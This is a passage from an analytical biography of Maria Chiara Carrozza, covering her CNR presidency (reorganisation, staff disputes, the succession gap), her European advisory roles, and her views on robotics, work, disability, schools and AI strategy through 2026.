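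Fit4MedRob addresses the question the conflicting stroke trials left open. According to a statement published by Università Campus Bio-Medico di Roma after the first year, the challenge is to show at which stage of rehabilitation each technology works best, and for which diseases, patients and age groups. The partners are also designing new robots to overcome the limits they find in existing ones. The programme began on 1 December 2022 and was to last 44 months, to the end of July 2026, but ISTC-CNR's *Fit4MedRob* gives 31 August 2026 as the closing date.

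### The reorganisation

The council's ordinary finances were weaker than these new projects suggested. Salaries took up almost all of its basic state grant, and its internal auditors warned that this was compromising its research programmes. In December 2021 the board calculated that its hiring plans would bring staff costs to 90.38% of the grant.

The CNR's accounting was also a problem. At the end of each year, the CNR carried forward uncommitted research money as if it already owed the money to someone. The ministry had objected in 2019, and the Corte dei conti had called for new accounting rules in its reports on 2018, 2019 and 2020, without success.

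Parliament used the budget law for 2022, law 234 of 2021, to offer the council more money in return for reform:

| Money | Condition or purpose |
|---|---|
| €20 million | The board approves a reorganisation plan within six months |
| €60 million a year from 2022 | €10 million for giving temporary staff permanent posts, €50 million for the reorganisation and its advisory board |
| A further €20 million a year from 2023 | The ministry's monitoring of the plan has a positive outcome |

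Together, the two annual sums came to almost 9% of the council's 2021 budget. In January 2022 the ministry appointed the advisory board, a group of prominent scientists known as the Supervisory Board. The CNR's own board approved the plan on 28 June, just before the deadline, and secured the first €20 million. The ministry asked for changes on 1 September, received a revised version on the 13th, and told the council on the 28th that it had adopted the decree approving it.

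The main scientific change was to replace the CNR's disciplinary sectors with fields like those of the European Research Council. Each researcher would choose one main field and several secondary ones, which was meant to make work across disciplines easier. Most other measures were administrative, including new software, central services for the institutes, a new recruitment system, and safer, more energy-efficient buildings.

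The administrative changes got furthest. The board adopted new accounting rules in October 2024, and on 1 January 2025 the council began moving to accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise rather than when cash changes hands. The Corte dei conti acknowledged that the council had done what the court had repeatedly asked. The scientific change was slower. By May 2024 the council had completed everything planned for 2022 but had not begun to choose the heads of the new fields, a step planned for 2023.

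Recruitment was slow too. The progress tables in CNR's *Monitoraggio sull'attuazione del Piano di riorganizzazione e rilancio* (2024) list 150 new posts: 128 administrative, 22 for technologists and none for researchers. Almost two years after approving the plan, the council had filled 13 of them. It had advertised many of the others but had to readvertise posts left over from earlier rounds. Building work was also uneven, and a €16.7 million redevelopment in Padua had yet to go out to tender.

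The Organismo Indipendente di Valutazione del CNR considered the reorganisation complete from October 2024. That is fair for the central offices and the accounts, but less so for the rest of the council. The number of institutes had been cut from 101 to 88 before Carrozza arrived, and in 2023 the council still had 88 institutes and the same 220 spending units. Its staff regulations still dated from 2005.

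### Temporary researchers

Carrozza told IIT in 2021 that Italian research needed steady investment as well as the recovery money. The council's staff figures show what happens when money arrives for only a few years:

| End of year | Permanent employees | Fixed-term employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,494 | 296 |
| 2021 | 8,327 | 147 |
| 2022 | 8,482 | 78 |
| 2023 | 8,538 | 781 |

The table leaves out the largest group of temporary researchers, those on research grants, who do not count as employees. The CNR had 3,913 such grants running in 2021.

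A 2017 decree, often called the Madia law, lets public bodies give permanent posts to people who have worked for them long enough on temporary contracts. The CNR had used it widely between 2018 and 2020, and in Carrozza's first year the unions wanted more of these appointments. According to the union USB, the council's director general promised at two meetings in October 2021 to hire all 330 people in one eligible group. Management then held off, saying it had to reassess all the candidates and be sure it could afford them in the long run. USB called a strike for 3 December, complaining that Carrozza was pleased with the budget law's governance provisions while the jobs remained blocked.

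This is one side's account of a labour dispute, but the argument about cost was serious because salaries already took up nearly the whole state grant. On 30 November, three days before the strike, the board agreed to give permanent posts to another group of researchers and technologists who met the legal requirements.

During 2022 the number of permanent researchers and technologists rose by 352, slightly more than the 330 people in the union's group. This figure also reflects retirements and ordinary recruitment, so it is only a rough guide to how many temporary staff gained permanent posts. But the size of the rise, along with the fall in fixed-term employees to 78, suggests that most of the group gained them.

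CNR then began hiring for the recovery projects. It had warned in its staffing plan that it was about to take on a considerable number of fixed-term workers with PNRR money (CNR, 2022). By the end of 2023 it had 781 fixed-term workers, ten times as many as a year before, and outside funds paid for 772 of them. That year the board also opened 1,871 promotions for permanent researchers and technologists.

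In *CNR, stanno per cominciare i licenziamenti* (2024), the union USB warned that dismissals were about to begin and called a national meeting of temporary staff for 26 June. It also demanded that the CNR extend expiring contracts and grants, urgently count how many people qualified under the Madia law, and start giving them permanent posts. USB put the number of jobs at risk at 3,000, which must have included people on grants because the council had far fewer fixed-term employees. Carrozza could extend contracts only while there was money to pay for them. A permanent solution needed a larger state grant, which only the government and parliament could approve.

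### The end of the term

Carrozza's four-year term ended in April 2025. The three board seats that the minister fills had been empty since January, which left only Carrozza and Nicola Fantini, the member elected by the staff. An automatic 45-day extension kept her in office until 26 May, when the director general's term also ended.

Two days later, the directors of the CNR's institutes protested in Prima Pagina News' *Cnr patrimonio da valorizzare, non da ostacolare* (2025) that the council had no legal representative, which they said had never happened before. The council could not approve its 2024 accounts or manage strategic funds, including those from the PNRR. The directors added that their repeated appeals had gone unanswered.

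On 12 June the minister, Anna Maria Bernini, appointed the three missing board members. On 23 June the new board elected one of them, Francesco Svelto, as vice president until a president took office, according to CNR's *Nomina Vice Presidente del Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche* (2025). By then the council had gone four weeks without anyone to represent it. On 25 July Bernini appointed Andrea Lenzi, an emeritus professor of endocrinology at La Sapienza in Rome, as president. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andrea Lenzi is the new president of the CNR* reports that Bernini thanked Carrozza for her work and commitment.

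The ministry and its selection committee bear most of the responsibility for the gap. Bernini's decree, published by MUR, shows that she named the committee on 25 November 2024, more than four months before the term ended. But the committee did not invite applications until 12 June 2025, over six months later and after Carrozza had left. The choice then took only 43 days, compared with 35 under Messa in 2021. An earlier call would have avoided the gap. Carrozza could not extend her own term or fill the empty seats, and the council's statute gave her no part in choosing her successor.

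Lenzi's term is two years rather than the usual four. The decree gives no reason, but it cites a law that allows retired people to hold such posts only if they are unpaid, and limits them to two years in certain senior posts. The council will therefore need another president in July 2027.

Carrozza was responsible for more of what happened inside the CNR, although she shared decisions with the board and the director general. During her presidency, the CNR carried out an accounting reform that had been overdue since 2019. It also decided to hire hundreds of people with project money, without secure funding to keep them afterwards.

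That problem was still unsolved in 2026. On 2 March, the union USB protested in *Il governo Meloni approva il licenziamento di 3000 precari* (2026) that parliament had passed the government's annual decree extending deadlines without prolonging the Madia law. USB said this condemned 3,000 temporary workers to dismissal, accused the presidents of the CNR and three other research bodies of complicity through silence, and began strike proceedings.

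### European work

Carrozza also took on European roles during these years. Her speaker profile for an Ambrosetti conference lists her as president of the European Science Advisors Forum, a network of people who advise governments on science, and of the G6, which links the CNR with five large research organisations in France, Germany and Spain.

She was also in the expert group that advised the European Commission on FP10, the EU's tenth framework programme for research, due to follow Horizon Europe in 2028. The group, led by the former Portuguese science minister Manuel Heitor, published its report, *Align, act, accelerate*, in October 2024. The group recommended a budget of €220 billion, more than twice that of Horizon Europe, reserved for research so that other programmes could not draw on it. It also proposed two new councils, one to steer research for industry and the other to steer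 research on social problems. Its other proposals included an experimental unit that could back risky ideas quickly and a funding scheme called "Choose Europe" to attract and keep researchers.

The Commission followed part of this advice. In July 2025 it proposed €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, well short of the experts' figure but still a large increase. It kept FP10 as a separate programme, but tied much of the research for industry to a new European Competitiveness Fund instead of giving it to the kind of council the experts wanted. It had launched a "Choose Europe" scheme for researchers earlier that year. The whole group produced the report, so these results cannot be credited to Carrozza alone.

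## Her views and advisory work on robots and artificial intelligence

In 2017, while Carrozza was still in parliament, Il Mulino published her short book for general readers, *I robot e noi* ("Robots and Us"). The book grew out of lessons she gave at the School of Politics in Rome in 2016, she explains in the English edition, *The Robot and Us* (Springer, 2019). She had returned to studying robotics after leaving the ministry in 2014 and found a rapidly growing body of writing on the subject, from economics and education to journalism and science fiction. She concluded that the production of goods and services was changing enough to alter work and daily life, and she wanted to understand the real effects of this "fourth industrial revolution" more than the theoretical ones.

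The English edition has 66 pages and five chapters, according to a review by Ruspini (2019), also titled *The Robot and Us*. It covers robots that have moved from factories into hospitals, schools, streets and homes, and ends with the prostheses and exoskeletons of Carrozza's own research. At that length, it can do little more than introduce its questions. She returned to several of them in September 2020 in *Intervista sulla robotica a Maria Chiara Carrozza*, an interview with the sociologists Cipriani, Nocenzi and Sannella.

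### What a robot is

Carrozza writes that everyone knows, or thinks they know, what a robot is, because films, novels and comics have explained it so often. That familiarity makes the science harder to get across. Her own account centres on autonomy, which she defines as the ability to carry out a task alone while adapting to changes in the surroundings in a way that suits the task. The philosopher Fabio Fossa (2018), in *Recensione a "I robot e noi"*, quotes the definition and takes it to describe a tool to which people hand over heavy, dangerous or boring work. Autonomy in this sense is always relative to a task. For example, a machine that cleans a swimming pool can be autonomous even if it decides only how to get round the pool.

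Carrozza says that developing a robot is like building oneself an alias, because even a robot that looks like neither a person nor an animal takes on features of a living system. Explaining this connection, she told Cipriani and colleagues that biorobotics has three parts that have to go together. Engineers study a natural movement, such as the way an octopus grips with a tentacle, reproduce it in a machine, and then make something useful to society. She said that people should build a robotic dog to understand how four-legged animals walk, not just to sell it, and that a toy or a companion for therapy may come of it later.

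Fossa liked the book, but he doubted that anyone could keep thinking of robots only as tools. He argued that the closest idea people have for a machine that obeys and acts by itself is the slave, a person treated as a tool. Anyone who thinks of robots this way will gradually come to see them more as persons, however often engineers explain the difference. Fossa also thought it practically impossible not to see oneself in a robot built with social skills, and warned that people who credit machines with human qualities can be deceived or psychologically hurt.

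Carrozza's own picture of the future shows how strong that pull is. In *Our friend the robot*, a chapter of the book, she imagines a woman baking a cake at home with the help of a one-eyed robotic lamp. The lamp follows her hands, measures the ingredients and corrects her mixing. It also praises her, and scolds her softly if she dirties too many utensils. A recipe book could supply the same instructions, but it wouldn't make her feel scolded. Even if the lamp is only a tool, it is designed to seem like something more.

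### Working across disciplines

The English subtitle calls the book's perspective "antidisciplinary", partly because of Carrozza's own history. In the second chapter, *On the way to robotics*, she writes that she had no formal background in robotics. She trained as a physicist and learned in laboratories on the border between microengineering, robotics and biomedical engineering.

Her general argument starts from a conflict between solving problems and teaching. The problems that the public and politicians bring to scientists never fit inside one discipline, so scientists from several have to work together. Students, however, learn by going deeply into one systematic body of knowledge, with its own methods and textbooks, and without that training there would be no specialists to work together. Carrozza accepts both needs. She told the sociologists that researchers should look at a problem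 without disciplinary barriers but leave its solution to people with the right skills. As scientific director of a network of hospitals, she could steer a neurologist's research, but she was not a doctor and could not do the neurologist's work.

Her "antidisciplinary" approach asks for collaboration among well-trained specialists, which many scientists who call themselves interdisciplinary would also accept. It matters most in what she wants from the humanities and social sciences. She said that engineers need a neuropsychologist to judge whether a robot helps an autistic child, and that they cannot work out alone how a robot should behave in a school. She thought that Italians too often suspected sociologists of speaking for the left, the right or the Church, while Americans accepted their authority on such subjects. She told interviewers that social robotics raised questions engineering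 could not answer, and that this was the moment for the humanities and social sciences to contribute.

Roberto Cipriani, one of the three, tested her on this by asking whether she had heard of Massimo Negrotti, who had studied robotics and AI at Urbino for decades. She had not. Cipriani blamed Italian universities for discouraging contact between disciplines, an explanation that is generous to her but probably right. Carrozza had been minister of research and had written a book in favour of such contact. If even she had not heard of Negrotti, goodwill among individual scientists is unlikely to be enough to bring disciplines together.

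### Work

Carrozza describes the present as a second wave of automation, driven by robotics and AI. A robot arm automates physical work, and AI adds what she calls cognitive automation, which can lighten, support or partly replace a job. In her view, robotics exists to take over heavy, unpleasant or tiring work.

Carrozza distinguished between how many jobs robots change or eliminate, which labour economists can calculate, and how threatened people feel, as they have since the mechanical looms of the first industrial revolution. She called her position pragmatic, favouring the use of robots where they help and the study of their effects. She said that replacing human labour altogether was not technically possible, and that robots and AI were not a threat for the time being because they performed worse than people.

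She said this in 2020, and her reassurance depended on the machines' limitations. AI has improved enormously since then, so the same reasoning now gives much less comfort, at least for work done on a computer. Her favourite illustration is also open to doubt. She had been swimming the day before the interview when the attendant dropped a cleaning robot into the pool, and she observed that a man who once worked with a net now supervised a device. This shows how a job can change, but not how many attendants a town with several pools will still employ.

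She expected wearable robots called exoskeletons to spread among factory workers, to take weight off their arms, and among people with spinal injuries who are learning to walk again. She thought walking was the hardest of these problems. She had a commercial interest in this market through IUVO, but she also spoke frankly about failures. Her group had tried for years to drive robots with shape-memory alloys, metals that return to a set shape when heated, but these were too slow. She said that after almost three decades of such attempts by robotics researchers, electric motors were still the best.

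### Care and disability

Carrozza told the sociologists that she took up rehabilitation robotics at about 35 because she wanted to be useful to the most fragile people. She said that disability is a characteristic of society, not of the person. It follows that engineers and teachers have a duty to find the right tool for someone the usual tools do not suit, such as a child with dyslexia.

She wanted evidence that such tools were effective before anyone adopted them, which is a strict requirement. The Don Gnocchi trial had tested arm robots in this way. A device that helps people walk is effective if they walk better or use less energy, which is fairly simple to measure. A robot in a classroom is harder to judge because a child's motivation counts as well as the result, so she would also measure whether pupils accept the robot, find it usable and enjoy it. Enjoyment is a risky measure by itself,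 since a new gadget can please children without teaching them much.

Ruspini, a sociologist, raised a different worry, that people may fear robots taking over the care of children and the elderly. She did not press the point against Carrozza, and recommended the book as a way to help people trust robots more. That recommendation is odd, because some distrust of robots is useful. A family choosing a robot for an elderly parent needs to know when to trust it, and Carrozza's insistence on measurement would help them more than general confidence would.

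### Misuse, bias and responsibility

In the passage of *I robot e noi* that deals most directly with danger, Carrozza writes that sensational journalism and unscientific fiction lead people to believe that machines are infinitely powerful, and so to fear "dark domination" by technology and by those able to design it. She answers that every robot, however advanced, is finite and imperfect, and that research moves human limits forward but never abolishes them.

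This rules out infinite power, but a machine with limited power can still do a great deal of harm. It also barely addresses the second half of the fear, that the designers of a technology will gain too much control over other people, since they could do so with an imperfect technology. Carrozza then concedes part of this. She says that robots can be used wrongly or maliciously whatever their designers intended, so society has to discuss their possible uses and the responsibility of the engineer.

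The passage establishes that engineers have some responsibility for misuse, but it does not divide the blame among the designer, the manufacturer, the owner and the user. Fossa thought that artificial agents blurred the line between tools and persons, and that philosophers would therefore have to reconsider responsibility itself, along with ideas such as freedom and understanding. For most robots now in use, that seems premature. If a cleaning robot injures a swimmer, a court can ask who built it, who maintained it and who switched it on, without first deciding whether the robot understands anything.

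In the 2020 interview Carrozza named more ordinary risks. Robots can spy on people or steal their data. When Mariella Nocenzi asked about gender bias, Carrozza said that robots can pass on the prejudices of whoever programmed them, so she wanted social scientists involved in the design. An interface can also shut out people with little education, so she asked for robots that every social group can understand and use. According to Ruspini, the book adds physical injury and the environmental harm from the materials used to make robots.

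Carrozza did not think ethics alone could deal with all this. Ethicists had been almost the only outsiders to work with engineers on such questions, and she had worked on them a good deal herself. But she also wanted a secular approach based on the public interest, which would mean checking whether a product harms the community or an individual citizen. She said people often mistake this for ethics. The distinction is useful because citizens who disagree about morality can still agree that a robot in a railway station should not record their conversations.

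### Schools

Ruspini found that one of the main needs raised in the book is to prepare children for robots that respond to them socially. In the interview, Carrozza compared the robot to a tablet, which some people design and many more use to read or create things. She does not want every pupil to become an engineer. A robot in school could help teach mathematics, biology or design, and could give pupils who prefer the humanities a way into technical subjects.

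She had firmer views on teachers than on machines. She said that teachers, from primary school onwards, have to master their subject, and that schools and universities should exchange far more than they do. She also objected that the rules for becoming a teacher changed with every minister, so young people would prepare for one qualifying course, see it abolished and start again. In her view, some ministers created confusion, whether they were from the left or the right. Her own short time in office was part of this rapid turnover of ministers.

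She also thought that no one should teach the same thing in the same way for thirty years. She suggested that older teachers at risk during the pandemic might move to other work or tutor pupils from home, making room for younger ones. The suggestion was consistent with her criticism, as minister, of careers based on seniority alone, but it would have required money for new posts.

### Advice to the Italian government

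Carrozza's official work on AI began in 2017 with the AgID task force. Its white paper, published in March 2018, covered AI in public services and set out nine challenges, including ethics, skills, data and the prevention of inequality. The task force proposed a national competence centre, a shared platform for data, code and trained models, and a transdisciplinary centre to debate ethical questions. Carrozza had argued for something like the transdisciplinary centre in her book a year earlier, but the idea was fairly common at the time, so the resemblance does not show that the proposal was hers.

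In October 2023 the government named a committee of 14 experts, including Carrozza, to write the Italian AI strategy for 2024 to 2026. The computer scientist Gianluigi Greco coordinated it. The full strategy appeared in July 2024, in four parts:

| Part | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Research | Develop Italian large AI models; keep and attract researchers |
| Public administration | Common guidelines for buying and developing AI systems |
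| Business | Specialists to help smaller firms adopt AI; support for start-ups |
| Training | AI in schools and universities; retraining for workers |

The committee also proposed a national register of datasets and models, and a foundation under the prime minister's office to carry out the strategy. Carrozza had first-hand experience of two of the four fields, research and training. But the proposals are the committee's and a poor guide to her personal opinions. She has also served on a Canada-Italy advisory group on AI.

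### The lecture and remarks of September 2026

The national congress of Italian engineers opened in Trieste on 23 September 2026, with AI among its subjects, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gli ingegneri guardano alle sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported. Carrozza spoke there about "Society 5.0", a Japanese government policy term for a society that closely combines digital systems with the physical world. *Professioni* (2026), on the news aggregator Zazoom, quotes her as saying that engineers have a decisive role in designing the home, the hospital and the factory. She said they should seek the impossible and sometimes change the rules, so that technology becomes closer to people, easier to understand and use, and respectful of the common good.

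She had also expressed the wish for technology that people can understand in her 2020 interview, but the emphasis on engineers had changed. The book discussed their responsibility in connection with misuse, and in 2020 she stressed what they could not do without sociologists. In Trieste she presented them as the people who would bring technology closer to everyone else. The occasion may explain much of this, since speakers at a profession's congress rarely say that the profession needs supervision. Still, "changing the rules" is hard to reconcile with the public interest unless someone other than the engineers decides which rules can be dropped.

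Two days later she gave a lecture, "Dare forma all'intelligenza" ("Giving shape to intelligence"), at the University of Bergamo's PhD Day. The local news site Bergamonews published the lecture with an introduction, which Zazoom's *Dare forma all'intelligenza* (2026) reproduces. According to the introduction, AI is changing the methods and skills of science and the relation between theory and experiment, which makes experimental science more important. Researchers still have to form hypotheses, compare them with the physical world and check the results critically.

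The argument is strongest for the comparison with the physical world. If AI makes it easy to produce many hypotheses, testing them becomes the slow and expensive step, and a trial of a new exoskeleton still needs patients and months of treatment. The argument is weaker for forming hypotheses, which AI can increasingly do too. Even if experiments become more important, experimenters may not, because machines could come to plan and run more of the experiments.

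In the lecture, Carrozza also gives AI a larger role than it had in her earlier thinking. In 2020 she spoke of it mostly as something to combine with robots, with machine learning recognising faces and voices and the robot doing the physical task. By 2026 she was describing AI as a technology that changes how scientists produce knowledge, including in fields that may never use robots.
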